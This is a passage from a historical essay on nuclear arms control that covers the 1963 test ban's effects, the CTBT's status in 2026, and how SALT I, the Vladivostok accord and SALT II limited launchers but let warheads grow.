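Whether the treaty caused this progress depends on what would have happened otherwise. If there had been no treaty, both countries could have tested in the air as well as underground, and their weapons would probably have advanced at least as quickly. A complete ban would have prevented the tests Walske described. The criticism therefore holds only if a complete ban was achievable in 1963, or would have become achievable soon afterwards if fallout had kept the public angry.

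A complete ban in 1963 seems unlikely, because Khrushchev would not accept the inspections that the Americans considered necessary. The argument about later years is stronger. No American administration made a serious attempt to revive the complete ban until Jimmy Carter took office in 1977. Richard Nixon rejected a Soviet proposal for one in 1974 and agreed instead to limit the size of underground tests. Protest over fallout might have forced an earlier attempt, but the Pentagon opposed a complete ban throughout, and public anger had not overcome that opposition before 1963.

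The treaty's defenders can point first to public health. Burr and Montford report that a 2001 study by American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. According to the Acronym Institute's counts, the two countries conducted 69 atmospheric tests after the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had conducted 175 in 1961 and 1962 alone.

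Kennedy also hoped the treaty would discourage new nuclear powers. Underground tests cost more, and a country new to testing would have to learn how to conduct them, but there is little evidence that this deterred anyone. In April 1964 an American intelligence committee concluded that neither geology nor cost would keep a country from testing underground. France and China found the change difficult. In 1973 the State Department estimated that moving underground would add $15 million to $20 million to the cost of French tests, and in 1980 a Chinese official said that his country had to test in the air until it was able to test underground. Both countries eventually moved underground, and the Ford administration approved technical help for France. India, Pakistan and North Korea later conducted all their tests underground. The extra expense may have discouraged some country that never tried,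 but it did not stop any country known to have wanted a test.

Defenders also describe the treaty as a step towards the complete ban of 1996, but governments set off more than 1,400 nuclear explosions between the start of 1964 and the end of 1996. The end of the Cold War probably did more to bring about that ban. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992. Still, the 1963 treaty gave governments a reason to build better detection networks, and the fourth safeguard may have done more for a complete ban than the promise in the preamble. In 1964 and 1965 the United States and Britain secretly agreed to extend their networks with stations as far apart as Mauritius, Pakistan and Fiji. By 2003, Burr and Montford write, monitors had a high probability of detecting any test larger than one kiloton.

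### The complete ban and testing policy in 2026

Negotiators in Geneva failed to agree unanimously on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in August 1996, so its supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. President Bill Clinton offered the Senate the same kind of bargain as Kennedy had, with six safeguards that included support for the weapons laboratories. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty on those terms, but this time the Senate rejected it, by 51 votes to 48, in 1999.

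*Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it by 24 September 2026. It is still not in force because all 44 countries named in an annex must ratify it first, and nine of them have either not ratified it or revoked their ratification. Among the nine, the United States and China have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Governments have nevertheless mostly observed the ban. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

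In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and the United States had conducted none by late September 2026. The American government has since accused China of a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, describes the monitoring data on that event as inconclusive. Russia and China deny Trump's accusations that they have been testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

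Seismic stations cannot always distinguish a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical blast or an earthquake. Negotiators faced a similar problem in 1959. The agency responsible for American nuclear warheads reported in September 2026 that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases, but they can begin only when it enters into force.

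For now, the inspectors can only practise. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's preparatory commission, described an exercise in Namibia in Kommersant's interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), published in November. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were investigating a simulated test. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites without waiting for the treaty. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has also been seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China.

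## SALT I: launchers frozen, warheads multiplied

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements that make up SALT I in Moscow. One was a treaty limiting defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit the warheads the missiles carried. The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), and the Soviet Union began to do the same in 1974. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s under the same launcher totals.

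Gerard Smith and other American officials had argued since 1969 that limiting launchers alone would shift the competition to warheads. Minutes, letters and tapes from the period show how they lost the argument.

### What the agreement froze

Neither country could start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. A country could add submarine tubes only if it removed an equal number of old launchers. The United States could go from 656 tubes to 710 by giving up 54 of its older land-based launchers (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The second and fourth columns show what would remain if each country traded old land-based launchers for all the submarine tubes it was allowed.

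| | US, 1972 | US, after trades | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, after trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,000 | 1,618 | 1,408 |
| Submarine tubes | 656 | 710 | 740 | 950 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,358 |

The Soviet Union could also keep more of its silos by trading in tubes on its older submarines, which the 740 did not include. Sources differ slightly on the Soviet total. Kieninger gives 1,607 land-based launchers, which would make the total 2,347. The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, gives the United States 744 submarine tubes, probably by mistake, since the other accounts agree on 710.

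The limit therefore left almost no room to add launchers, but both sides could expand their forces in ways the agreement did not count. They could modernize their missiles and replace them with better ones, provided they did not enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent or convert launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones. The agreement also did not cover bombers or land-based mobile launchers. The United States had about 450 bombers and the Soviet Union about 190.

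The Americans accepted the smaller number of launchers because they were not building any. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), talking points that their online publisher attributes to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, estimates that the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate it could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles in five years. The agreement allowed it 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine was not due until the 1980s. According to the talking points, the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)".

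### Multiplying launchers by warheads

The American submarine force had 41 boats with 16 missile tubes each, or 656 tubes in total. If each missile could attack one target, a submarine could attack 16. The new Poseidon missile carried ten warheads, so a submarine armed with it could attack 160. The navy converted 31 of the 41 boats to carry Poseidon during the 1970s.

The 1,054 land-based launchers consisted of 54 old Titans and 1,000 newer Minutemen. According to the talking points, MIRVs would raise the number of Minuteman warheads from about 1,100 to about 2,100. The Minuteman III carried three warheads, so the higher figure fits a force of 550 Minuteman IIIs and 450 older Minutemen with one warhead each (550 × 3 + 450 = 2,100).

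| | Launchers | Separate targets before MIRVs | Separate targets with MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman force | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 31 submarines with Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Both | 1,496 | 1,496 | 7,060 |

The table counts targets because many of the older submarine missiles carried three warheads that fell around a single target. By this measure the two forces became almost five times as capable without any new launchers. But Poseidon's warheads were small and not very accurate, and James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973, considered them useless against Soviet missile silos. They could still destroy cities, ports and airfields.

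In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended the agreement with similar arithmetic in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. According to Kieninger, who cites the letter from the archives, Haig credited the 1,710 American missiles with about 5,900 warheads and put the Soviet total at 3,700. That is about 3.5 warheads per launcher for the United States and 1.6 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had no MIRVs yet, so Haig must have counted something beyond one warhead per missile, perhaps bombs on aircraft or clusters of warheads aimed at one target. The comparison favoured the United States only while the Soviet Union lacked MIRVs.

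### Smith's case for a ban

President Lyndon Johnson approved the MIRV programme in January 1965. Its main justification was that American missiles might have to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The State Department and Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed it because they expected the Soviet Union to develop MIRVs in response. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Talks with Moscow were about to begin, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia later that month delayed them until November 1969, when Nixon was president.

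To work, a ban on MIRVs had to come before flight testing was complete. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests but could not count the warheads on a deployed missile, so a country that had finished testing could deploy MIRVs in secret. By June 1969 the United States had tested its land-based MIRVs seven times and planned 21 more tests over the next year.

That spring Smith proposed that both countries "Stop Where We Are", with no more launchers, no MIRVs and no further missile defences. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for 19 June, General Royal Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, objected that banning MIRVs meant controlling technology, which was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith replied that controlling technology was the whole point of arms control and cited the 1963 test ban as an example. Without such controls, he said, the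 arms race could continue and become even more expensive. His agency's analysis suggested that 79 per cent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 if both sides stopped, while Smith thought only 44 per cent would survive without an agreement.

When the group met again on 17 July, Kissinger asked why anyone would choose a comprehensive agreement over a limited one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. Smith answered with his warning about the "permitted channels" and added, "You might fool yourself that you have accomplished something." He also thought that a limited agreement would recognize Moscow as an equal in exchange for too little, and that a broad ban would make cheating easier to notice because any new activity would be suspicious.

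Kissinger understood the argument that a limited agreement would shift the arms race into the areas it permitted, and he included it when he summarized the disagreement for the president. The White House therefore knew about the MIRV problem beforehand.

### The offer of April 1970

Nixon wanted to keep MIRVs because they offered a technological lead while the Soviet Union was catching up in launchers. He told Kissinger in October 1969 that they were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on", and he did not let Smith raise them in the first round of talks. The Soviet delegates did not raise them either. The Senate, however, voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

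In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviets proposed instead to ban production and deployment, allow testing and have no inspections. Each proposal suited the country that made it. Under the American terms, the United States would have finished most of its testing and could have kept making the warheads, while the Soviet Union could not have developed its own. Under the Soviet terms, the United States would have had to stop production while Soviet engineers caught up.

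Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the offer to satisfy Congress and be refused in Moscow. According to the talking points of 1972, however, the Soviet Union was to blame for rejecting limits on the activities that were easiest to verify. The demand for inspections had a technical basis, since American intelligence officials agreed that they could not verify a ban on deployment from a distance. But a State Department memorandum of 13 March 1970, published by the National Security Archive, warned that inspecting warheads on deployed missiles "would almost certainly not be negotiable" and proposed monitoring flight tests instead. Kissinger's scientific advisers also believed that the United States could police a ban without inspectors. Kieninger's account of the motive is convincing given Nixon's stated wish to protect the programme, but it does not establish that a fairer offer would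 have succeeded.

John McCloy, the chairman of the president's outside advisory committee on arms control, wanted the government to pursue a ban on MIRVs. In June 1970 he wrote to Nixon that the United States was moving toward an agreement "which almost insures a new round of arms competition". The American MIRV tests ended successfully that summer, so a ban on testing would then have hurt only the Soviet Union. McCloy's committee asked for another attempt that December, and Kissinger promised to give its points "the fullest consideration", according to a letter in the National Security Archive. On 12 May 1971 McCloy warned again that ceilings on missile numbers alone would permit a new competition in MIRVs. Eight days later Nixon announced a preliminary deal to limit missile defences and some offensive weapons. In August he told the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

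Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 June 1972 that he was confident the American lead in warheads would last for the period of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The agreement, he said, had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. Smith had warned about this same diversion, but Kissinger presented it as a benefit.

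### What the Pentagon wanted in return

On 6 June 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund a new missile submarine, the future Trident, and other offensive weapons. He also wanted the B-1 bomber. According to the OSD Historical Office, the Joint Chiefs supported the talks on a similar condition, that research and development on new offensive systems would continue.

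Nixon wanted the weapons but disliked the threat, and in a conversation taped later that month he called Laird "too belligerent, too threatening" (Office of the Historian, *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*). He feared that tying the agreements to new weapons would start a fight with senators who wanted arms control but not the weapons, so he wanted officials to defend the agreements and the weapons separately, on their own merits.

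This was compensation, though looser than Kennedy's written assurances of 1963. Trident and the B-1 were already in development, so the agreement did not create either programme. Laird's threat may have helped them get money sooner or protected them from cuts. The United States was already deploying MIRVs, so it needed no such bargain for them.

The tape also contains a small but unusually clear case of entitlement. The missile-defence treaty allowed each country to protect its capital, and Nixon reminded his advisers that he had never thought the United States should build the Washington site. Yet he had told congressional leaders that he wanted it, because not building it after negotiating for it would send the Russians "the wrong signal", but Congress never funded the site.

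### The Soviet Union catches up

Kissinger's confidence did not last long. Within a year of the signing, officials showed Nixon that the Soviet Union had flown two new land-based missiles for the first time since the agreement, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. When Nixon asked what the United States had tested, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Nothing, except confidence testing of existing missiles."

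The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. Kieninger reports that it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. If it started with one warhead on each of roughly 1,600 launchers, it would have had about 4,600 by the end of 1979 at that rate. Some American intelligence projections were as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, which would have required the Soviet Union to add warheads more than twice as fast.

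MIRVs also made the unequal launcher ceilings more important. A Soviet lead of several hundred launchers mattered less while American missiles carried more warheads, but Soviet missiles were generally larger and could eventually carry more. Smith's agency had predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its heaviest missiles by 1978. A force of 400 such missiles would have 3,200 warheads, enough to aim three at every Minuteman silo. Multiple warheads made a first strike more tempting for both sides, since one missile could destroy several missiles still in their silos.

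By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. The next month he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles until the Interim Agreement expired, while the United States kept the MIRVs it already had. Brezhnev refused. In private, Kissinger called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

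### Did the freeze cause the growth?

The American evidence does not support the claim that the SALT agreements caused the buildup they permitted. Johnson had approved MIRVs seven years before the Interim Agreement was signed, and the first test took place 15 months before the talks began. Yet Kieninger writes that the Interim Agreement "spurred the arms race", and the Pentagon's history similarly concludes that the SALT agreements made the competition worse by leaving MIRVs and modernization unrestricted.

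The United States was also not adding warheads to make up for lost launchers, because the freeze did not force it to give up any launchers it had planned to build. Nixon admitted this in the taped conversation. He had told Republican leaders that the United States was "not limiting ourselves in any way" that Congress had not already imposed by refusing to pay for more weapons. He had reason to make the agreement sound harmless, since he was trying to win over sceptics, but the talking points also describe an American missile programme with no planned launchers for the freeze to stop.

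The Soviet Union was building submarines quickly, and the agreement probably left it with fewer than it could have built. Its planners may have put more warheads on their missiles to compensate, but the main decision to develop MIRVs seems to have come earlier. The CIA had detected what it took to be the first signs of a Soviet programme by June 1969, and the new missiles that flew within a year of the signing must have taken several years to design. A simpler explanation than the freeze is that the Soviet Union was imitating the United States, as McNamara had predicted. Kieninger relies on American records, however, and only Soviet ones could show whether the freeze made the programme larger.

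There is better evidence that the agreement helped excuse the growth. MIRVs were originally meant to get past large missile defences, but the treaty signed on the same day kept those defences small. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed this out on 3 August 1972 (Congressional Record, 1972). He complained that the Senate had just passed a military procurement bill that continued the offensive buildup, and that earlier agreements had often "simply accelerated the arms race in areas not covered". Haig (1972) told the president in *Report from Dr. Kissinger* that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had made much the same prediction to Kissinger in June. By then the administration was using MIRVs to sell the agreement. When asked why the Soviet Union could have more launchers, it cited the American lead in warheads, and it could hardly give up the warheads without losing that argument.

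How much harm the agreement did depends on what it is compared with. Without any deal, both countries would probably have built at least as many warheads. The National Security Archive argues that nationwide missile defences would have pushed each side to deploy more missiles with MIRVs to penetrate them, and Kissinger told Congress in 1972 that limiting defences reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. A ban on MIRVs in 1969 would have prevented most of the growth in the American table above, and the Soviet growth that followed, but Nixon would not let Smith propose one. Smith had heard that Soviet officials thought a ban on MIRV tests could come quickly, but they were junior and he dismissed this as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". Moscow had rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and it might also have refused to stop testing a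 weapon that only the United States had flown.

The launcher totals also caused a political problem in the United States. In May 1972 Marshall Wright, a State Department official who dealt with Congress, warned that only "the most sophisticated 5%" of Americans would accept a lower American ceiling on the grounds that the Soviet Union had been building launchers and the United States had not. According to NTI, both houses of Congress urged the president on 30 September to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The Interim Agreement was due to expire in October 1977, and shortly beforehand both governments announced that they would keep observing it while they negotiated a replacement. The Americans wanted the replacement to set equal ceilings, even though in 1972 they had no plans to build more launchers.

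## Vladivostok and SALT II: ceilings with room to build

Two years later Congress got an outline of the equal ceilings it had asked for. Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles from October 1977 to the end of 1985. Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), which the 1972 freeze had not limited. Negotiators took until June 1979 to turn the outline into a treaty, SALT II. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments promised to observe it, and the United States stayed within its limits until November 1986.

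### Why the United States asked for 2,400

In September 1974 Ford's staff told him that the unequal ceilings of 1972 had stopped no American programme. But their briefing, in the National Security Council's *NSC Meeting, 9/14/1974* (1974), called the Soviet advantage on paper "admittedly unfortunate". The next month Brezhnev proposed another unequal deal to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The Soviet Union would have 2,400 launchers and the United States 2,200, with the extra 200 offsetting British and French missile submarines.

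Kissinger saw little military harm in this. According to the OSD Historical Office, he told Ford that the planned American force came to only 1,976: 1,000 land-based missiles, 736 missiles on submarines and 240 new B-1 bombers. He thought building even to 2,200 would be expensive and unnecessary, and he doubted that the Soviet Union could gain much from 200 extra launchers. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers because of the likely political reaction at home.

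The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Vladivostok records Brezhnev suggesting that both countries have a limit of 2,400, provided that Ford gave him a letter saying the United States would not actually build its last 200 weapons. Kissinger refused, saying that such a letter would be politically dangerous and might not bind the next president. Brezhnev then asked about unequal limits for the whole period. Kissinger replied that he would personally prefer them on strategic grounds, because with equal numbers "our last 200 would not be very good systems". He said they might be useful against China but not against the Soviet Union. To reach 2,400, the United States would have to keep old B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines in service. Ford agreed with Kissinger's reasoning but said he could not get Congress to accept unequal numbers. Brezhnev accepted equal ceilings and dropped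 the request for a letter.

The Americans therefore turned down a lower limit for themselves although they had no plan to use the difference.

The limit on MIRVs was closer to an actual programme. Kissinger (1974) explained in *The Vladivostok Agreement*, a defence of the accord that officials sent to editorial writers and members of Congress, that "we geared the MIRV limit to a minimum program". His aides Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1974), in *SALT Fact Sheet*, a memorandum with a text for the press, put the Pentagon's full programme at 1,450 MIRVed missiles by 1983. The limit of 1,320 would cut that by about 9 per cent. On delivery vehicles, they wrote, there was "essentially no constraint" on what the United States planned to deploy.

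### How much room each country had

Estimates of the headroom varied with the number of bombers counted. Sloss (1978), in *SALT Two*, calculated that Moscow would have to remove about 150 delivery vehicles and Washington could add about 250. Leon Sloss, a State Department official, evidently wrote the assessment soon after the summit, though it was published later. Along with SALT II, the two governments signed a list of their forces as of 1 November 1978, which implies a smaller difference.

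| | US delivery vehicles | Soviet delivery vehicles | US MIRVed missile launchers | Soviet MIRVed missile launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, December 1974 | 2,300 | 2,500 | – | – |
| Sloss, for 1975 | 2,147 | 2,548 | – | – |
| Agreed data, 1 November 1978 | 2,284 | 2,504 | 1,046 | 704 |
| Vladivostok ceiling | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,320 | 1,320 |

According to the agreed data, the United States could add 116 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union had to remove 104. Sloss had counted 437 American bombers, while the governments counted 574, probably because the treaty included aircraft in storage. By either count, the American force was below the overall ceiling and the Soviet force was above it. Both countries were below the MIRV ceiling, and the Soviet Union had more than twice as much room for new MIRVed missiles as the United States.

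These differences understate how much each country could build, because each could also replace its existing weapons. Sloss calculated that if both replaced all their older weapons by the end of 1985, the United States could deploy as many as 665 new delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union more than 1,500. The Soviet Union could therefore reduce its total and still renew most of its force, with several warheads on many missiles that had carried only one.

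### "An obligation to stay up to that ceiling"

On the morning of 2 December Ford met his advisers to prepare for the press conference where he would announce the numbers. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1974), he told them that since they had set a cap, "we have to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". Kissinger answered that if Congress did not keep the forces up, the result would be "perceived inferiority". In October Kissinger had told Ford that even 2,200 launchers were more than the country needed.

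Reporters pressed Ford on the same point that evening. According to the White House transcript, he denied that the accord permitted "an agreed build-up" and said it would reduce part of the buildup already under way. When a reporter asked if this meant lower defence spending, Ford said it did not, because strategic weapons took up only part of the budget and the country had to keep its forces up to 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVs.

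Another reporter noted that American forces had not quite reached the ceiling and asked whether Ford would stay below it or try to reach it. "I intend to stay below the ceiling," he replied. "That is the agreement". But he added that the United States had an obligation to stay up to the ceiling, and that his budget would keep its forces "either up to or aimed at that objective". These answers are consistent only if staying below the ceiling meant not exceeding it.

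The accord contained no obligation to reach 2,400, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's fact sheet stated that it required no additional programmes. Ford seems to have derived the obligation from equality, which he called the keystone of the programme and his negotiators had sought for political reasons. Once the two governments had announced equal ceilings, a smaller American force could look like a concession, even if officials thought extra weapons would be of little use.

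A reporter asked Ford how the accord could be a cap when it limited neither the number of warheads on each missile nor *throw weight*, the load a missile can carry. Ford said the limits on delivery vehicles and MIRVs were a cap, but he also described the freedom to build larger missiles with more warheads as one of the agreement's benefits. When the reporter asked whether he would call that an arms race, Ford said it would be an attempt to achieve equality. He expected to spend about $18 billion a year, plus inflation, on strategic weapons until the two countries negotiated lower limits.

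The Soviet draft also used the language of entitlement, stating that each side "will be entitled to" 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles. Lodal reviewed the draft for Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* and raised several objections, but none to that phrase. In the 1979 treaty, each party instead agreed to limit its forces to a number "not to exceed" the ceiling. The draft's wording is weak evidence of intent, because "entitled to no more than" is an ordinary way to express a limit. Ford's remark to his advisers is stronger evidence, because he was talking privately about the budget he meant to seek.

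A few days later General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a speech to a military electronics association. The Press' *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974), a New Zealand newspaper report, said he favoured a buildup within the limits, but his quoted words were vaguer. He called the accord a first step towards reductions and wanted the United States to keep its arsenal adequate "within the bounds of mutual agreed constraints". He would probably have asked for an adequate arsenal without an accord too, so the speech shows only that he thought the new limits allowed the country to keep one.

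### Objections to the height of the ceiling

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who supported large defence budgets, thought the ceiling was too high and wanted Congress to send the accord back for renegotiation. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought* reported Kissinger's reply that if Congress wanted lower numbers, it should also vote up to $10 billion for new weapons to give the Soviet Union a reason to agree. On this view, the United States could get a lower ceiling only by building more first. Kissinger may have been right about Soviet bargaining, but Brezhnev had already offered to accept a lower number for the United States alone.

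Kissinger said privately that it made no difference whether the ceiling was 2,400 or 2,200, since either side could destroy the other many times over at any level under discussion. Schlesinger, the defence secretary, asked his colleagues not to say this in public because talk of overkill would not help the Pentagon get its budget through Congress.

Arms controllers disliked the ceiling for a different reason. Paul Doty, in *Strategic Arms Limitation after SALT I*, objected that it allowed most of the weapons both countries were planning. He still saw some value in the accord because it settled disputes that had blocked progress for years. The Soviet Union had stopped demanding that the limits cover American aircraft based in Europe or compensate it for British and French submarines. He thought this would allow the two countries to negotiate real limits later.

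Sloss noticed that people who normally disagreed about arms control all found this agreement inadequate. Some supporters of arms control feared that competition would continue inside the limits. Sceptics expected the high limits to encourage competition, which the Soviet Union would win with its larger missiles. A third group doubted that the agreement would affect competition much either way and objected mainly to the administration's exaggerated claims. Sloss thought that limits as much as 25 per cent lower would have made little strategic difference, but he took seriously the fear that the United States would come under pressure to start major new programmes just to reach the agreed level.

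### From the outline to the treaty

The Vladivostok accord left the status of two weapons unresolved, which delayed the treaty. One was the long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. The OSD Historical Office reports that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained of "11,000 free warheads" that the United States might put on cruise missiles outside the ceiling. The other was the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the Americans thought could reach the United States on a one-way flight. The Soviet government insisted that it was not an intercontinental weapon.

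There is little sign that the ceiling prompted either the American cruise missile or the Soviet Backfire bomber, though both could have become cases of displacement. The Pentagon wanted cruise missiles to penetrate Soviet air defences and to attack targets with conventional explosives. Schlesinger thought the Soviet Union had designed the Backfire mainly for targets near its borders. The treaty counted heavy bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. It left out the Backfire, but Brezhnev promised to build no more than 30 a year.

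Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept the overall ceiling of 2,400 until 1 January 1981, when the ceiling would drop to 2,250. Within that total it set three smaller limits. The table compares these limits with the forces the two governments declared on the day they signed.

| SALT II limit | Permitted | US, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
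|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles only | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Land-based MIRVed missiles | 820 | 550 | 608 |

*The treaty counted missile launchers. It counted a launcher as MIRVed if its type had been developed and tested for MIRVed missiles.*

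These terms were tighter than those of 1974. Bombers with cruise missiles now counted toward the same limit of 1,320 as MIRVed missiles, and the overall limit of 2,250 would have required the United States to remove 33 weapons and the Soviet Union 254. But the treaty never entered into force, so its deadlines for dismantling the excess never became binding.

The treaty also began to restrict warheads. Neither country could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type. Each could introduce one new type of light land-based missile with up to ten warheads, and a submarine missile could carry up to 14.

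SALT II still left room for a large buildup. A country could have deployed 13,520 warheads within the limit of 1,200 MIRVed missiles by putting ten on each of 820 land-based missiles and 14 on each of 380 submarine missiles. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have reached this total without replacing many of the missiles it had in 1979.

### The 131st bomber

The American total never reached 2,400, but the United States did fill the narrower limit of 1,320, mainly with cruise-missile bombers and new submarine missiles. The air force began converting B-52s to carry cruise missiles in 1981 and planned to continue until 1990, well after the added bombers would push the total over that limit.

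In June 1985, as the total approached 1,320, President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would dismantle an older submarine with Poseidon missiles. This would let the country keep observing the limits while the Soviet Union corrected what he considered violations. In May 1986 he chose to dismantle two more. A Pentagon paper attached to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* attributes the 1986 retirements to cost, since the submarines' reactors had run out of fuel. The 1985 retirement is therefore better evidence that the ceiling restrained the United States. Each submarine had 16 missiles, so the three would account for the 48 American weapons that a Senate aide said the country had dismantled to comply.

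On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He cited Soviet violations, which by the American account included testing and deploying a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty permitted only one. In November his advisers unanimously recommended overhauling two more Poseidon submarines and deploying the next bomber without retiring anything. Dismantling one of those submarines would have made room for 16 bombers.

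The United States exceeded SALT II's combined limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers on 28 November 1986, when its 131st cruise-missile B-52 landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that the plane was not carrying any missiles at the time. If it was the first weapon over the limit, the United States must also have had 1,190 MIRVed missiles. The combined total had grown by about a quarter since June 1979, when it was 1,049.

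This growth does not seem to have happened because the government felt entitled to build up to the limit. In 1974 the Pentagon had planned to have 1,450 MIRVed missiles by 1983, and the actual number was still well below that, though delays to new missiles probably account for much of the shortfall. The administration did not slow the bomber conversions to stay within the limit or stop them when they reached it. The treaty left room for a programme that the air force wanted for its own reasons, and the government abandoned the limit once it became inconvenient.

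The Soviet Union gave up more old weapons. The Los Angeles Times cited the Senate aide's figure of more than 500 Soviet missiles and bombers dismantled to stay within the treaty, although many may have been due for replacement anyway. The newspaper also wrote that the administration had not accused Moscow of deploying more weapons than the treaty allowed. The Pentagon paper did make that charge in a draft announcement, but White House officials chose a shorter one.

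### What the Soviet Union would otherwise have built

Ford was relying on intelligence estimates when he told reporters that the ceilings were far lower than the forces he would otherwise have expected by the mid-1980s. At the morning meeting on 2 December, he told his advisers that the lowest, middle and highest projections for Soviet forces all exceeded the agreed limit. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said the same was true of MIRVs. But when Ford asked how much he could publish, Colby warned that many of the projections were matters of judgment and "might be open to attack".

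Schlesinger suggested saying that the Soviet programme "could go beyond" 2,400, which was a safer claim than saying that it would. Sloss was sure that both countries could exceed 2,400, but he had considerable doubt that they would have done so without an agreement. He wrote that the new Soviet land-based missiles appeared to be replacing old ones, and that he could see no military reason for Moscow to want many more than the 950 submarine missiles that the 1972 agreement allowed.

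The agreed data partly support him. The Soviet total hardly changed in more than four years, from about 2,500 at the time of the Vladivostok meeting to 2,504 in 1979. However, the 1972 limits were in effect throughout that period, and in 1979 the Soviet Union had 950 submarine launchers, exactly the number permitted. Since the Soviet navy stopped right at the limit, it may well have wanted more, whatever the military reason.

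The projections for MIRVed missiles look worse. Kissinger told the December meeting that the Soviet government had wanted 1,000 of them in a five-year agreement and that the Americans "knew that was their minimum program", but in June 1979 the Soviet Union had 752. The Vladivostok ceiling of 1,320 can't explain the shortfall, since it would have allowed all 1,000. Either the programme ran late or the Soviet negotiators had asked for more than they needed.

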